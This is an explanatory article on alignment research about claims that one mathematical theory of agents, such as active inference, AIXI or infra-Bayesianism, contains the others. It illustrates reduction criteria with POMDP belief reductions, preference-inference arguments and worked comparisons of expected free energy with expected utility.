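# Claims that one theory of agents contains the others in AI alignment research

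## The theories of agency and the claim that one contains the rest

An agent is anything that has goals, learns about its surroundings and uses what it has learned to plan. People and some AI systems are agents. A theory of agents, or framework, is a set of definitions and theorems with which researchers try to describe what agents in general believe, want and do. Researchers in AI alignment, who try to make AI systems pursue the goals people intend for them, work in several frameworks, including active inference, infra-Bayesianism, the theory of AIXI and the selection theorems programme. Researchers who work in one framework sometimes make a containment claim, which is that their framework contains another, or all the others. One framework contains another if every agent or result of the second appears in the first as a special case, perhaps after someone fixes a parameter or adds an assumption.

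Vanessa Kosoy's research programme, the learning-theoretic agenda, aims to develop a general mathematical theory of agents. *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* (Kosoy 2023) compares the use of such a theory to that of theory in cryptography. Given a mathematical model, a researcher can prove that an AI design is aligned within the model, which leaves the question of whether the model's assumptions hold in the actual machine. They may not hold, just as a provably secure protocol doesn't protect a user whose password is easy to guess. Kosoy also argues that experiments alone aren't enough, because without a theory nobody knows how far their results extend to larger systems or other architectures. A theory also provides a vocabulary that helps people reason informally. For example, someone who understands heat, work and entropy reasons better about engines, even without calculating anything.

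*Embedded Agency* (2019), by Abram Demski and Scott Garrabrant, starts from the gaps in existing theory. It compares Alexei, who is playing a video game, with Emmy, who is acting in the real world. Alexei is outside the game, interacts with it only through the controller, and can hold every possible game in his head. Emmy is part of the world she wants to change, smaller than it and made of the same material. Demski and Garrabrant feel they understand how Alexei works and would like to understand Emmy equally well, since an AI system acting in the world is in her position.

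Many alignment researchers use none of these theories. *Agent Foundations*, an index of work on them at LessWrong, the forum where much of that work appears, says at the outset that other researchers prefer more prosaic approaches.

### The shared vocabulary

Most of these frameworks use probability and utility. A probability is a number from 0 to 1 for how strongly an agent expects something, and a utility is a number for how much the agent values an outcome. Suppose a farmer with nearly ripe barley gives hail this week a probability of 0.2. She values a full harvest next week at 100, a smaller one today at 60 and a flattened field at 0. Only the comparisons between these utilities matter, so she would make the same choices if she doubled all three or added ten to each.

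Her expected utility for an action is the average of the values, weighted by the probabilities. Waiting scores 0.8 × 100 + 0.2 × 0 = 80 and harvesting today scores 60, so an expected utility maximiser waits. If the chance of hail rises to 0.5, waiting scores 50 and she harvests. Several coherence theorems derive this rule from conditions on an agent's preferences. The best known are by von Neumann and Morgenstern and by Savage. Kosoy takes the theorems as evidence for the rule and gives more weight to the control theory, game theory and reinforcement learning theory that people have built on it.

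The farmer chooses once. For agents that choose repeatedly, researchers often split value into rewards, one number for each step. They look for a good policy, which is a rule that picks an action, or gives each action a probability, in every situation. For example, a robot vacuum cleaner in a two-room flat might get one point of reward for each dirty room it cleans. One policy is "Clean if this floor is dirty, otherwise go to the other room." In reinforcement learning, the robot starts without a good policy and finds one by trial and error.

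To turn the flat into a Markov decision process, or MDP, an engineer lists the possible states (which room the robot is in, which rooms are dirty), the actions, the reward, and the probability of each next state given the present state and action. "Markov" means that once the engineer knows the present state and action, knowing how the robot got there doesn't help predict what comes next. If the robot's sensor detects only the dirt directly under it, the engineer has a partially observed MDP, or POMDP. The other room is still either clean or dirty, but the robot has to estimate which, say from how long ago it last cleaned there. Because the robot never sees the full state, it can't use a rule from states to actions. Its policy has to work from the history of observations, or from a belief, which is a probability distribution over states computed from that history.

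Two quantities from information theory complete the list. The surprise of an outcome with probability p is −log p, so rare outcomes are more surprising, and the entropy of a distribution is its average surprise:

H(p) = −Σ p(x) log p(x).

With logarithms to base 2, a fair coin has an entropy of 1 bit per toss, and a coin that lands heads nine times in ten has about 0.47 bits. The Kullback–Leibler divergence, or KL divergence, measures how far one distribution is from another:

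D(p‖q) = Σ p(x) log (p(x)/q(x)).

The Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence of a distribution p from a distribution q is zero when the two are equal and positive otherwise. If p is a fair coin and q is a coin that lands heads 90% of the time, the divergence is about 0.74 bits. Swapping the coins changes it to about 0.53 bits. A theorist who uses KL divergence to compare the outcomes an agent predicts with the outcomes it prefers therefore has to say which distribution comes first.

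### Four frameworks

Active inference comes from neuroscience. According to *Information as Maximum-Caliber Deviation* (2026), Karl Friston proved in 2003 that variational inference, a way of approximating Bayesian reasoning when the exact calculation is too hard, could work in certain models of neurons. It says the proof was part of the free energy principle, a larger proposal with which Friston hoped to unify several competing theories of the brain. The principle has since grown into the claim that any system that persists apart from its surroundings can be described as minimising free energy. *Reinforcement Learning or Active Inference?* (Friston, Daunizeau and Kiebel, 2009) starts from the fact that an organism survives only within a limited range of states (a fish must stay in water, for example) and asks how it must perceive and act to stay there. In current versions, an active inference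 agent chooses actions by minimising expected free energy, which combines distance from preferred outcomes with expected information gain.

AIXI is older than most of these theories. In *A Theory of Universal Artificial Intelligence based on Algorithmic Complexity* (2000), Hutter asked what the most intelligent possible agent would do if it began with no knowledge of its environment. His answer, which he then wrote AIξ, was an agent that maximises expected reward under a mixture of all computable environments. The agent itself is uncomputable. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind report that Hutter co-wrote, treats the theory as a well-understood endpoint for the whole continuum of machine intelligence.

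Kosoy and Alexander Appel, who posts as Diffractor, introduced infra-Bayesianism in August 2020 with *Introduction To The Infra-Bayesianism Sequence*. They wanted to know how an agent can learn and act well when the true environment is not among its hypotheses. Learning theorists call this situation nonrealizable, and Kosoy and Appel consider it unavoidable for any agent that is part of its own world. Their agent represents its beliefs as a set of probability distributions (a credal set, or a generalisation of one) and picks the policy with the best worst case over that set.

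John Wentworth proposed the selection theorems programme in 2021. A selection theorem describes the structure agents will have if some process, such as natural selection or the training of a neural network, selects them for performance in a broad class of environments. Wentworth wants to identify what he calls the agent's type signature, which includes what kind of object a goal or a world model is. *Understanding Selection Theorems* uses Pac-Man to explain why the environment matters. An agent that stores the world as a grid of pixels does well at Pac-Man, because the screen shows everything a player needs, but the same representation can make an agent fail in other environments.

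### Different questions

A mouse in a maze with some cheese illustrates how the theories differ. Hutter asks what a perfect mouse would do with unlimited computing power and no information about the maze. Kosoy and Appel ask how much cheese a real mouse can be sure of getting when the maze doesn't exactly match any it can imagine. Friston wants equations that describe any mouse that continues to be a mouse, whatever it is looking for. Wentworth asks what must be inside the heads of mice bred over many generations for how much cheese they find.

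How an ideal agent should choose and what an agent can learn are questions whose answers can differ sharply, even for a very simple world. Kosoy imagines two possible environments. In one, action A puts the agent permanently in a good state and action B puts it permanently in a bad one. In the other, the effects are reversed. An ideal agent should choose the action that leads to the good state in the more probable environment. But an agent can't learn anything useful, because its first action permanently determines its state. Learning theorists measure success by regret, which is how much less an agent earns than the best policy would have earned in the same environment, and no policy has low regret in both of these. AIXI has the same difficulty on a larger scale. By definition, it does best on average over its mixture of environments, but this alone doesn't guarantee that it does well in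 the one it is in.

A separate difficulty with description is that any behaviour, however foolish, perfectly maximises some utility function, namely one that gives a high score to exactly that behaviour. Any system can therefore be described as maximising something, and the description alone gives no reason to expect the system to be competent, or to do one thing rather than another tomorrow. Kosoy thinks that a better theory can avoid this problem and recover real goals from behaviour. Others have argued that behaviour alone will never be enough to identify a system's goals.

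One framework can contain another in some respects but not others. Suppose somebody proves that the perfect mouse obeys Friston's equations. The equations then describe the perfect mouse, but it doesn't follow that a mouse that obeys them is anywhere near perfect, that it is guaranteed to eat, or that breeding would produce it. The proof might be very good, but it would transfer only a description from one framework to the other, not the advice, the guarantee or the causal story. A reader who hears that one theory "contains" another therefore needs to ask which of these four the claim includes.

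### What depends on a containment claim

*Decision, Inference, and Information* (Sweeney, Ruiz-Serra and Harré, 2025) reports that active inference is widely promoted as containing expected utility theory, optimal control and reinforcement learning, but that there are few systematic accounts of the connections. Hutter set out to support the claim that every AI problem fits within his model. Kosoy describes quantilization and Nash bargaining as special cases of infra-Bayesianism. In quantilization, an agent picks at random from the top fraction of its options. In Nash bargaining, it maximises the product of several expected utilities. She adds in the same passage that infra-Bayesianism can itself be recast as an ordinary expected utility game against an adversary, so the claims evidently don't place the theories in a single hierarchy.

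Claims that one theory contains the others matter to people entering the field, who can't learn everything. Kosoy told the interviewer Will Petillo that her programme builds on statistical and computational learning theory, algorithmic information theory and control theory. A student of active inference first needs variational inference and, for the 2009 paper, a good deal of the mathematics of random dynamical systems. The separate routes are visible on LessWrong, where a newcomer can find a reading list and video lectures for the learning-theoretic agenda, a separate introduction to credal sets, and the announcement of AIXI Labs, a safety organisation that opened in July 2026 with its own fellowships and research posts, and with money from the UK AI Security Institute's Alignment Project. A student can sensibly start with one framework and pick up the rest as special cases if it really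 does contain them, but otherwise she may spend years learning mathematics that doesn't suit her problem.

Researchers also use containment claims to decide which results they can reuse. The founders of AIXI Labs believe that reinforcement learning agents which keep learning over long periods converge towards some version of AIXI as they grow more powerful, though they say this claim needs more rigour. They plan to study risks and safeguards in variants of AIXI and apply what they find to agents built on language models. A commenter on the announcement found it plausible that one can define, on paper, a sequence of agents that approaches AIXI, but saw little reason to believe that the systems companies actually train form such a sequence. Developers use reward as a signal to bring out the behaviour they want, the commenter argued, whereas AIXI treats reward as the goal itself. A theorem about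 how AIXI treats its reward channel applies to commercial systems only if they do form such a sequence. In the discussion under *The AIXI perspective on AI Safety* (2026), Cole Wyeth, who works at AIXI Labs, concedes that statements about AIXI will hold for real systems only asymptotically, if at all.

Wyeth's essay also shows that safety researchers in different frameworks assume different kinds of access to an agent, a difference that a mathematical embedding could easily miss. Those who use singular learning theory, a mathematical account of how neural networks learn, study the network's fine internal structure throughout training. AIXI theorists picture an explicit goal attached to a learned predictive model that is close to a black box. A researcher who switches frameworks will think of different safety measures, even if the agents are provably the same.

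A successful claim that one theory contains another can make work on the other look unnecessary. Friston and colleagues took the mountain-car problem, a standard test in which a car too weak to drive straight up a hill must first back away from it to gain speed, and solved it with an agent that minimises free energy. They say that such agents reproduce the policies that reinforcement learning finds, without any notion of reward, value or utility, and they suggest that the usual talk of maximising reward "may represent a slight misdirection" in explaining adaptive behaviour. A reinforcement learning researcher could accept the result and conclude that, if both methods lead to the same actions, free energy might be the unnecessary concept.

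## What it takes to show that one theory contains another

To show that one theory contains another, researchers have to give a translation that works for every problem the contained theory covers, and then prove what the translation preserves. Two theories that give the same route up the hill for the same car agree on one problem, which isn't enough to show that one contains the other.

Philosophers of science have studied the same task in physics, where they call it reduction. One example in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Scientific Reduction* is the reduction of heat to the kinetic energy of molecules. The textbook account of what this takes goes back to Ernest Nagel's work of 1961 and has two conditions, which *Marrying the merits of Nagelian reduction and functional reduction* sets out. For each concept F in the laws of the old theory, there has to be a concept P in the new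 one that applies to exactly the same things:

∀x (Fx ⇔ Px).

Philosophers call these statements bridge laws or bridge principles. One must then use them to deduce the laws of the old theory from those of the new one. For a gas, the bridge law connects temperature with the average kinetic energy of the molecules, and a physicist can then deduce that the pressure in a sealed tank rises as the gas gets hotter.

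Showing that one theory contains another requires deducing the old theory from the new one, as well as stating bridge laws. A theorist of agents who notices that rewards in one framework look like preferences in another, and that both include beliefs, still has to do the deduction. That is most of the work, and even in physics it often gives only an approximation of the old theory. Newton's laws of motion, for example, follow from special relativity only for speeds far below that of light.

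### How much a translation preserves

The weakest relation between two theories is an analogy. Comparing a farmer who learns from bad harvests to a species adapting to a dry climate may give somebody an idea, but nobody can deduce anything about the farmer from it. A shared vocabulary is a slightly stronger relation. Economists and meteorologists both use probabilities, which helps them talk to each other, but neither field contains the other.

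A map that preserves choices turns each agent of one theory into an agent of another that takes the same actions under stated conditions. For the farmer with the nearly ripe barley, waiting scores 100 × (1 − p), where p is the chance of hail, and harvesting today scores 60, so she waits whenever p is below 0.4. Her neighbour follows the rule "Wait if the chance of hail is below 0.4" without thinking about utility. They will harvest on the same day as long as her utilities stay the same. If a buyer offers more for early barley, she'll lower her threshold while he keeps using 0.4.

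A stronger map also carries over theorems. Suppose the chance of hail is 0.2 and somebody offers the farmer a perfect forecast. She would then harvest early only if hail was coming, so her expected utility would rise from 80 to 0.8 × 100 + 0.2 × 60 = 92, which makes the forecast worth 12 points to her. Her neighbour makes all the same choices, but his rule contains no utilities, so the mathematics of the value of information can't be used to work out what a forecast is worth to him.

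Two theories are equivalent only if each can be translated into the other. For example, maximising a reward is equivalent to minimising a cost equal to minus that reward, and changing the signs turns a theorem about one into a theorem about the other. Philosophers who write about theoretical equivalence disagree over how much the translations must preserve. Under the stricter definitions, translating a theory into the other and back must return the original.

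Five questions help to place a containment claim among these relations:

1. Is the map explicit? Given any agent of the contained theory, somebody should be able to write down its counterpart.
2. Which property does it preserve? It may be the actions, the values, the guarantees about learning or the internal mechanism.
3. What conditions and limits does it need? A result that holds only as some parameter goes to zero may not apply to any agent that anyone could build.
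4. Does the containing theory exclude anything? If it has a counterpart for every conceivable behaviour, then of course it has one for the agents of the other theory.
5. Does the map give a new result about the contained theory?

A good way to examine a very broad claim is to find out what it excludes. The reward hypothesis, well known in reinforcement learning, is that all goals and purposes amount to maximising the expected sum of a single reward signal. In *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2023) set out to specify completely which requirements a goal must meet for the hypothesis to hold, rather than to confirm or refute it.

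### A reduction that works: beliefs as states

The reduction of POMDPs to MDPs does well on all five questions. *Planning and acting in partially observable stochastic domains* (Kaelbling, Littman and Cassandra, 1998) illustrates the idea with four squares in a row, the third of which is the goal. The agent can tell when it is on the goal, but the other three squares look the same to it. It can try to move east or west. Each move succeeds with probability 0.9 and otherwise takes the agent in the opposite direction. If a wall is in the way, the agent stays where it is.

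At first the robot is equally likely to be on any of the three ordinary squares, so its belief is (0.33, 0.33, 0, 0.33). It moves east and doesn't see the goal, which changes the belief to (0.10, 0.45, 0, 0.45). After it moves east again and still doesn't see the goal, the belief is (0.10, 0.16, 0, 0.74), so it has probably been bumping against the wall at the east end. The general rule for the new belief, after action a and observation o, is Bayes' rule:

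b′(s′) = O(o | s′, a) Σ_s T(s′ | s, a) b(s) / Pr(o | a, b).

Here T is the probability of moving from state s to state s′, and O is the probability of the observation in the new state. The denominator makes the new probabilities add up to 1. For instance, the robot is on the fourth square after its first move only if it was already there and hit the wall, which has probability 0.9 × 1/3 = 0.3. The probability that it doesn't see the goal is 2/3, so the new probability that it is on the fourth square is 0.3 divided by 2/3, or 0.45.

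To build the MDP, a theorist makes each belief a state and keeps the actions as they were. The probability of moving from one belief to another is the total probability of the observations that would produce the new belief. The reward for an action is its average over the states the robot might be in:

ρ(b, a) = Σ_s b(s) R(s, a).

Suppose the robot gets one point for reaching the goal and has one move left after its two moves east. Given its present belief, another move east has an expected reward of about 0.22 and a move west about 0.68, so the robot should turn round. A policy that used only the current observation couldn't make it do so, because such a policy assigns the same move to all three ordinary squares.

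The values carry over because a belief contains everything in the robot's history that helps to predict what comes next. With one move left, the value of an action depends on the history only through ρ(b, a). With t moves left, the best achievable value is

V_t(b) = max_a [ρ(b, a) + γ Σ_o Pr(o | a, b) V_{t−1}(b′)],

where γ is a discount factor that makes later rewards count for less. If the values with t − 1 moves left depend only on the belief, then so do the values with t moves left, and one can continue in this way for as many moves as one likes. The best policy based on beliefs is therefore as good as the best policy based on complete histories. The same holds for an agent with an unlimited future and discounted rewards. An optimal policy for the belief MDP, together with the belief update, gives optimal behaviour in the original POMDP, with no loss.

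Kaelbling and colleagues point out that the reward function looks odd, because the robot seems to be rewarded merely for believing that it is in a good place. This is harmless if the robot's model of the world is correct and it updates its belief exactly, since the belief then gives the true probability of each state. Those are substantial conditions, and if the model is wrong, the robot may choose actions that look good only because of its mistaken beliefs.

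The conversion also makes the problem harder to solve. The original problem has four states, but the new one has infinitely many, because its states are beliefs and a belief can be any list of four probabilities that add up to 1. A standard way to solve an MDP is to go through all the states repeatedly and improve the estimated value of each, which is impossible with infinitely many states. The number of possible plans is finite for a fixed number of moves, but it grows very quickly. A plan has to specify what to do after every possible series of observations, so with two actions and two observations there are 128 plans for three moves and more than two billion for five.

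The translated problem also has a structure that makes it easier to solve. The expected value of any fixed plan is an average of its values in the different states, weighted by their probabilities under the belief, so it is a linear function of the belief. The best achievable value at each belief is the highest of these lines (or planes, with more than two states), which makes it convex and piecewise linear. Usually most plans aren't the best for any belief, so a planner can discard them. Operations researchers had worked out much of this earlier. Kaelbling and colleagues contribute an algorithm that looks for a belief at which some other plan does better than all the plans kept so far, adds the best plan for that belief, and stops when no such belief exists.

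Convexity also explains why the robot should sometimes look for information, even if curiosity isn't one of its goals. It can generally expect more reward when it is more certain where it is, because it can choose a more suitable action. Looking around is worthwhile if it leads to enough extra reward to outweigh what the robot gives up by looking.

Wei (2024) notes in *Value of Information and Reward Specification in Active Inference and POMDPs* that only some MDPs with beliefs for states come from a POMDP. In those that do, the reward is linear in the belief, and the belief changes by Bayes' rule as observations arrive. Expected free energy also implies a belief MDP, but with a different reward and different dynamics.

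The conversion also works in the other direction, since an MDP is a POMDP in which the observation reveals the state. Each class of problems therefore contains the other, but this is weaker than strict equivalence because the two conversions don't undo each other. Turning the robot's four-state problem into a belief MDP and then treating that as a POMDP gives a problem with infinitely many states.

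### A reduction that is empty: a reward for following the policy

That any behaviour maximises some utility function is also a containment claim. To make it precise for a robot vacuum that drives into the same wall all day, call the robot's policy π and define a reward function by

R_π(s, a) = 1 if π(s) = a, and 0 otherwise.

The robot earns a point at every step, the most it could earn, and the same construction works for any policy that picks one action in each state. The map is explicit, preserves every choice exactly and does not require taking a limit, while many serious proposals lack at least one of these properties. But the map rules out no behaviour, and it produces nothing new because writing down the reward requires already knowing the whole policy.

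Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, use this reward function in an argument about learning what people want by watching them. They describe a person as a reward function R and a planner p that turns rewards into a policy, so that p(R) = π. The planner includes the person's rationality and irrationality. They show that every reward function fits every policy if one can choose any planner. A chess champion may want to win and be very good at it, or want to lose and be extraordinarily bad at it. She may also want nothing and have a planner that ignores rewards and produces excellent chess. Watching her for longer doesn't help, since the argument assumes that the observer already knows her complete policy.

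Armstrong and Mindermann show that preferring the simplest explanation doesn't help. They measure the simplicity of a planner-reward pair by the length of the shortest program that produces it. In any programming language that can express a few basic operations briefly, three degenerate pairs are within a small constant of the simplest pair that fits the policy. They are R_π with a planner that maximises immediate reward, −R_π with a planner that minimises it, and a reward of zero everywhere with a planner that always outputs π. Changing the signs of both the planner and the reward also makes almost no difference to the length, so we can't use simplicity to distinguish a person's real values from their exact opposite.

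The two also argue that the description people would consider reasonable is longer than the degenerate ones. It would have to specify, for example, exactly how much an irrelevant number affects what someone will pay for chocolate, and why the effect is weaker for wine. They support this conjecture with examples but don't prove it. They conclude that an observer needs "normative assumptions" about which goals are likely or what counts as roughly rational, and that no amount of observation can supply these. They hope that a few such assumptions, with enough data, will be sufficient.

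Kosoy answers this argument in *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* with a measure of agency called ADAM, which involves searching for the utility function and prior that best account for a policy. A pair scores well if the policy is good at maximising the utility function and if the function and the prior have short descriptions. A utility function that only rewards following the policy has to include a description of the policy, so it is about as long as that description and typically earns no credit. Kosoy suggests reading the score as the number of bits in the policy's description that contribute to its agency.

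The proposal is unfinished. Kosoy conjectured that two utility functions with the same ideal policy must be essentially the same, at least in a certain local sense. In the discussion under *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda*, a reader asked about changing the utilities in situations the agent never reaches, and Kosoy agreed that the conjecture as stated is false. Another reader pointed out that a very short program can be a powerful optimiser if it has enough time to run, so it might score low despite being highly agentic. Kosoy replied that she expects this version of the measure to be only a toy model, and that a realistic one would have to account for computing time.

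Her approach also assumes something about the planner. ADAM looks for something the policy maximises. This rules out the champion who wants to lose but is bad at losing. Armstrong and Mindermann would presumably call this a normative assumption. It seems reasonable for a chess champion but harder to defend for people making decisions they later regret.

### Unification in the philosophy of science

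Philosophers ran into a similar difficulty when they tried to define explanation as unification. Michael Friedman proposed in 1974 that science gives understanding by reducing the number of facts people have to accept without explanation. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *20th Century Theories of Scientific Explanation* summarises Philip Kitcher's different version as deriving descriptions of many phenomena by reusing as few patterns of argument as possible. The patterns also have to be stringent, which means that they put many restrictions on the arguments that fit them. Newton's theory is a model case because he accounted for the motion of planets and falling objects in the same way.

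The pattern "α, therefore α" is a problem because it alone covers every fact, although it isn't stringent. For any good set of patterns, one can also construct another set that derives each of the same conclusions from itself and is just as stringent by Kitcher's definition. In *Explanatory Unification*, Kitcher (1981) therefore added a rule against spurious unification. It excludes any pattern that would let one derive any sentence whatever if one changed the instructions for filling in the blanks.

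Gijsbers (2011), in *Explanation and determination*, argues that this rule excludes both too much and too little. It excludes ordinary logical inference, which can explain things, as when a rose is red because John planted it and John plants only red roses. But it permits "α is bigger than the moon, therefore α is bigger than the moon," because nobody could derive every sentence from that pattern.

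The same trick works with agents. Someone could allow the reward R_π only for policies that real mice follow. The resulting theory would exclude most conceivable behaviour, but it would still only repeat a list of what mice do. Because a theory can pass the fourth question and still be empty, the fifth question, about new results, is also needed.

Gerhard Schurz and Karel Lambert avoid the problem by considering the hypotheses an explanation adds as well as the observations it accounts for. As Gijsbers describes their theory, each new hypothesis counts against unification, and a hypothesis that accounts for only one observation makes knowledge less unified overall. Kosoy's penalty for long utility functions works in much the same way.

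A sound deduction may not explain its conclusion. Given the position of the sun, one can calculate the length of a flagpole's shadow from the pole's height, or the height from the shadow's length, but the shadow doesn't explain why the pole is that tall. Similarly, a reward function correctly calculated from a policy may not be the reason for the behaviour.

A framework might pass all five tests and still not be the best explanation of a real system, because that depends on evidence about the system. Colombo and Wright (2016), in *Explanatory pluralism*, examine the claim that predictive processing, a theory of the brain with a free energy formulation, is a grand unifying theory. As a test case, they review three hypotheses about what dopamine neurons do when they respond to rewards. Roughly, dopamine may produce the pleasure of a reward, make the reward attractive, or signal the difference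 between the reward an animal expected and the one it got. Colombo and Wright conclude that the evidence supports keeping several explanations and doesn't justify the claim of a grand unifying theory. Their conclusion concerns one system and rests on the evidence of the time. It leaves open whether all three hypotheses could be written in terms of free energy. If they could, neuroscientists would still need to find out which of them is true.

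### The case for a common language

A defender of broad frameworks could reply that these tests would disqualify some of the most useful ideas in science. Expected utility theory excludes nothing if the utility function can be anything, as the robot at the wall shows, but it becomes informative once the utilities are specified. Anyone can check the claim "This robot maximises the number of dirty rooms it cleans", which would be false if the robot spent the day at the wall. Kosoy recommends starting from plausible assumptions and trying to build a theory on them. The theory's richness, its connections with other knowledge, its explanatory power and its practical usefulness would each be evidence that the assumptions were on the right track.

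A common language can also move methods from one field to another. Much of Kaelbling and colleagues' paper explains results from operations research to people in AI. The POMDP formalism doesn't distinguish actions that change the world from actions that gather information, which suits robots because most actions do both. A robot that stops to ask for directions learns something and also arrives later. Wei puts active inference and reinforcement learning into the same form and can then use existing tools to bound the regret of an active inference agent.

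According to Robertson, Kiverstein and Kirchhoff, researchers who work on the free energy principle disagree about whether its models describe their targets even approximately. Those who think the models don't do this regard them as useful fictions that help to generate predictions. On this view, a successful translation into free energy terms needn't reveal anything about how a brain works, and one can judge it by whether the predictions improve.

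All of this is a good reason to learn a broad framework, but it doesn't justify skipping the theories that people express in it. For example, a student who knows probability theory will find POMDPs much easier to learn, but she will still have to study them.

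## Active inference and expected utility

In March 2025 Richard Ngo, an AI safety researcher, wrote that active inference includes expected utility maximisation as a special case. The neuroscientists who developed active inference had already made this claim. *The anatomy of choice* (Friston, Schwartenbeck and colleagues) considers agents that minimise the KL divergence between the states they desire and the states they can reach, and presents expected utility as a natural consequence. *Sophisticated Inference* (Friston, Da Costa and colleagues, 2020) says that expected free energy "subsumes several special cases", including expected utility. *Active Inference as a Model of Agency* (Da Costa, Zhao and colleagues, 2024) says that active inference "englobes" the principles of expected utility theory.

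### Two forms of expected free energy

An active inference agent uses two probability distributions over the future. Q contains its predictions, so Q(s | a) is the probability of the hidden state s after action a, and Q(o | a) is the probability of observing o. C contains its preferences and gives a high probability to whatever the agent wants to observe. A hungry mouse has a C in which it almost certainly finds cheese. Writing P(o | s) for the probability of an observation in a given state, the expected free energy of an action is

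G(a) = D(Q(o | a) ‖ C(o)) + Σ_s Q(s | a) H(P(o | s)).

The agent chooses the action with the lowest G. The first term of G, called risk, is the KL divergence of the predicted observations from the preferred ones. The second, called ambiguity, is large if the agent expects to reach states where its observations will be mostly noise. Da Costa and colleagues compare the effect of this term to how a person who has lost their keys at night starts looking under the streetlight, because they can see there.

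The same quantity has a second common form:

G(a) = −Σ_o Q(o | a) log C(o) − I(a).

Extrinsic value, Σ_o Q(o | a) log C(o), is the average log preference for what the agent will observe. Intrinsic value, I(a), is the information the agent expects to gain about the hidden state, measured as the average KL divergence of its beliefs after the observation from its beliefs before it. The two forms are equal because the risk is −Σ_o Q(o | a) log C(o) minus the entropy of the predicted observations, and the information gain is that entropy minus the ambiguity.

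Papers define these terms differently, and many measure risk over hidden states instead of observations. *Reframing the Expected Free Energy*, by Champion, Bowman and colleagues, shows that this version is never smaller than the one above if both use the same P(o | s), and that the two are equal if the agent sees the state directly. *Sophisticated Policies from Epistemic Priors* (2026) also includes novelty, the information an agent expects to gain about the parameters of its model. These differences don't affect the basic comparison with expected utility.

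### Turning utilities into probabilities

Ngo's map treats utility as log probability. Given a utility function U, one sets

C(o) = exp(U(o)) / Z,

where Z makes the probabilities add up to 1. With two possible outcomes worth 0 and 1, for example, the preferences are about 27% and 73%. The logarithm of C(o) is then U(o) − log Z, and the extrinsic value of an action is its expected utility minus log Z. Since log Z is the same for every action, an agent that maximises extrinsic value makes exactly the choices of an expected utility maximiser.

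This half of the map is sound. Wentworth had used the same idea in *Utility Maximization = Description Length Minimization*, where maximising expected utility is equivalent to giving the world a short description in a particular code. That code assigns short descriptions to outcomes with high utility, just as an efficient code does to outcomes with high probability.

The remaining term is the information gain, which Ngo leaves out. Friston and colleagues also leave it out when they derive expected utility, and so does *Probabilistic Principles for Biophysics and Neuroscience* (2024). But deleting the term produces a different formula, so to show that expected utility is a special case, one has to find settings of the original formula in which the term makes no difference.

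*Active inference, Bayesian optimal design, and expected utility* (Sajid, Da Costa and colleagues, 2021) derives two special cases of active inference that illustrate the problem. The first is optimal Bayesian design, a theory of how to choose the most informative experiment. If the agent prefers all observations equally, extrinsic value is the same for every action, so the agent maximises information gain. This is a special case in the strict sense, because the theorist is free to choose the agent's preferences, C. To get the second case, expected utility, Sajid and colleagues set the information gain to zero. No choice of C can do that, since the information gain depends only on what the agent predicts and how good its senses are.

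The information gain does drop out in some environments. An agent learns nothing, whatever it does, if its observations are pure noise or if every action has a perfectly predictable result.

One might expect it to drop out whenever the agent can see the whole state, since nothing is hidden. It doesn't. If the observation is the state, the ambiguity is zero and the information gain equals the entropy of the outcomes, so

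G(a) = −(expected utility of a) − H(Q(o | a)) + log Z.

The agent scores actions higher when their results are unpredictable, even though it will see exactly what happens. *Sophisticated Inference* is consistent with this. Friston and colleagues first treat hidden states and observations as the same, which gives a method engineers call KL control. They reach expected utility only by then removing intrinsic value.

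### A preference for variety

Suppose a mouse can choose between two tunnels. Tunnel A always leads to cheddar, which has a utility of 1.1. Tunnel B leads to Brie or Camembert with equal probability, and each has a utility of 1. The mouse knows all this and can see what it gets. An expected utility maximiser takes tunnel A.

If the mouse now has preferences proportional to exp(U) and minimises KL divergence, it takes tunnel B, although it likes everything there less than the cheddar. Without the log Z term, tunnel A scores −1.1, because its outcome is certain and has no entropy. Tunnel B scores −1 − log 2, or about −1.693, and lower scores are better.

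The preference distribution helps explain this. It gives cheddar a probability of about 0.36 and each of the other cheeses about 0.32. A mouse that tries to match this distribution does better by spreading its outcomes over two cheeses than by making one of them certain.

Multiplying all the utilities by the same number changes the result:

| Utilities multiplied by | Score of tunnel A | Score of tunnel B | Choice |
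|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −1.1 | −1.693 | B |
| 5 | −5.5 | −5.693 | B |
| 10 | −11 | −10.693 | A |

The mouse switches when the multiplier passes about 6.93, the point at which the extra utility of cheddar outweighs log 2.

This is a problem for the map. Doubling all the farmer's utilities doesn't change her preferences, but it changes the preference distribution the map produces, which may lead to a different action. Adding a constant to every utility has no effect, since Z cancels it. Multiplying the utilities doesn't change the action either, as long as the agent considers only extrinsic value. It can change the action when one adds the entropy or information gain, which comes in fixed units and doesn't grow with the utilities.

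A defender could reasonably say that the scale describes something real, because a mouse that mildly likes cheese differs from one that is desperate for it. But the map then needs a number in addition to the utility function, and expected utility theory doesn't supply it. *Reward Maximisation through Discrete Active Inference* (2020) accordingly includes a temperature parameter in the preference distribution. As the multiplier goes to infinity, the entropy matters less and less, and in a one-step problem with finitely many outcomes it eventually affects only ties. Expected utility maximisation is therefore a limiting case of this kind of agent.

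The choice can also depend on how finely one lists the outcomes. Suppose the theorist lists Brie and Camembert as a single outcome, "soft cheese", with a utility of 1, and applies the map again. Tunnel B now has a certain outcome and scores −1, so the mouse takes tunnel A. An expected utility maximiser takes tunnel A with either list.

### Two mazes

In *Addressing the Subsumption Thesis*, Kuhn (2025), of the University of St. Gallen, approaches the claim from economics. He points out that mainstream welfare economics is based on adding up the interests of agents who maximise expected utility. If expected utility maximisation were only a special case of a better theory, economists might have to reconsider which policies they call optimal. Kuhn examines two simulations in which active inference agents appear to do better than expected utility maximisers. Both use a T-maze, in which one of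 the two upper arms contains a reward and a cue in the lower arm reveals which.

In the first, by Sajid and colleagues, a mouse has two moves and can't leave an upper arm once it has entered. It assigns a utility of 6 to finding the cheese and −6 to choosing the wrong arm. Over 50 trials, the active inference mouse always went to the cue and then to the cheese. A mouse that maximised information gain went to the cue and then stayed there or returned to the centre, because it had nothing left to find out. The mouse that maximised expected utility was equally likely to begin each trial by going to the cue or staying where it was. Sajid and colleagues explain that this mouse "does not care about the information inferred".

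Kuhn replies that an expected utility maximiser should care about the information, because it helps the maximiser get the cheese. With a reward of 1 and a punishment of −1, picking an arm blindly is worth 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × (−1) = 0, while going to the cue and then to the reward is worth 1. With the utilities that Sajid and colleagues used, and their 98% chance that the correct arm gives the reward, going to the cue first is worth about 5.8.

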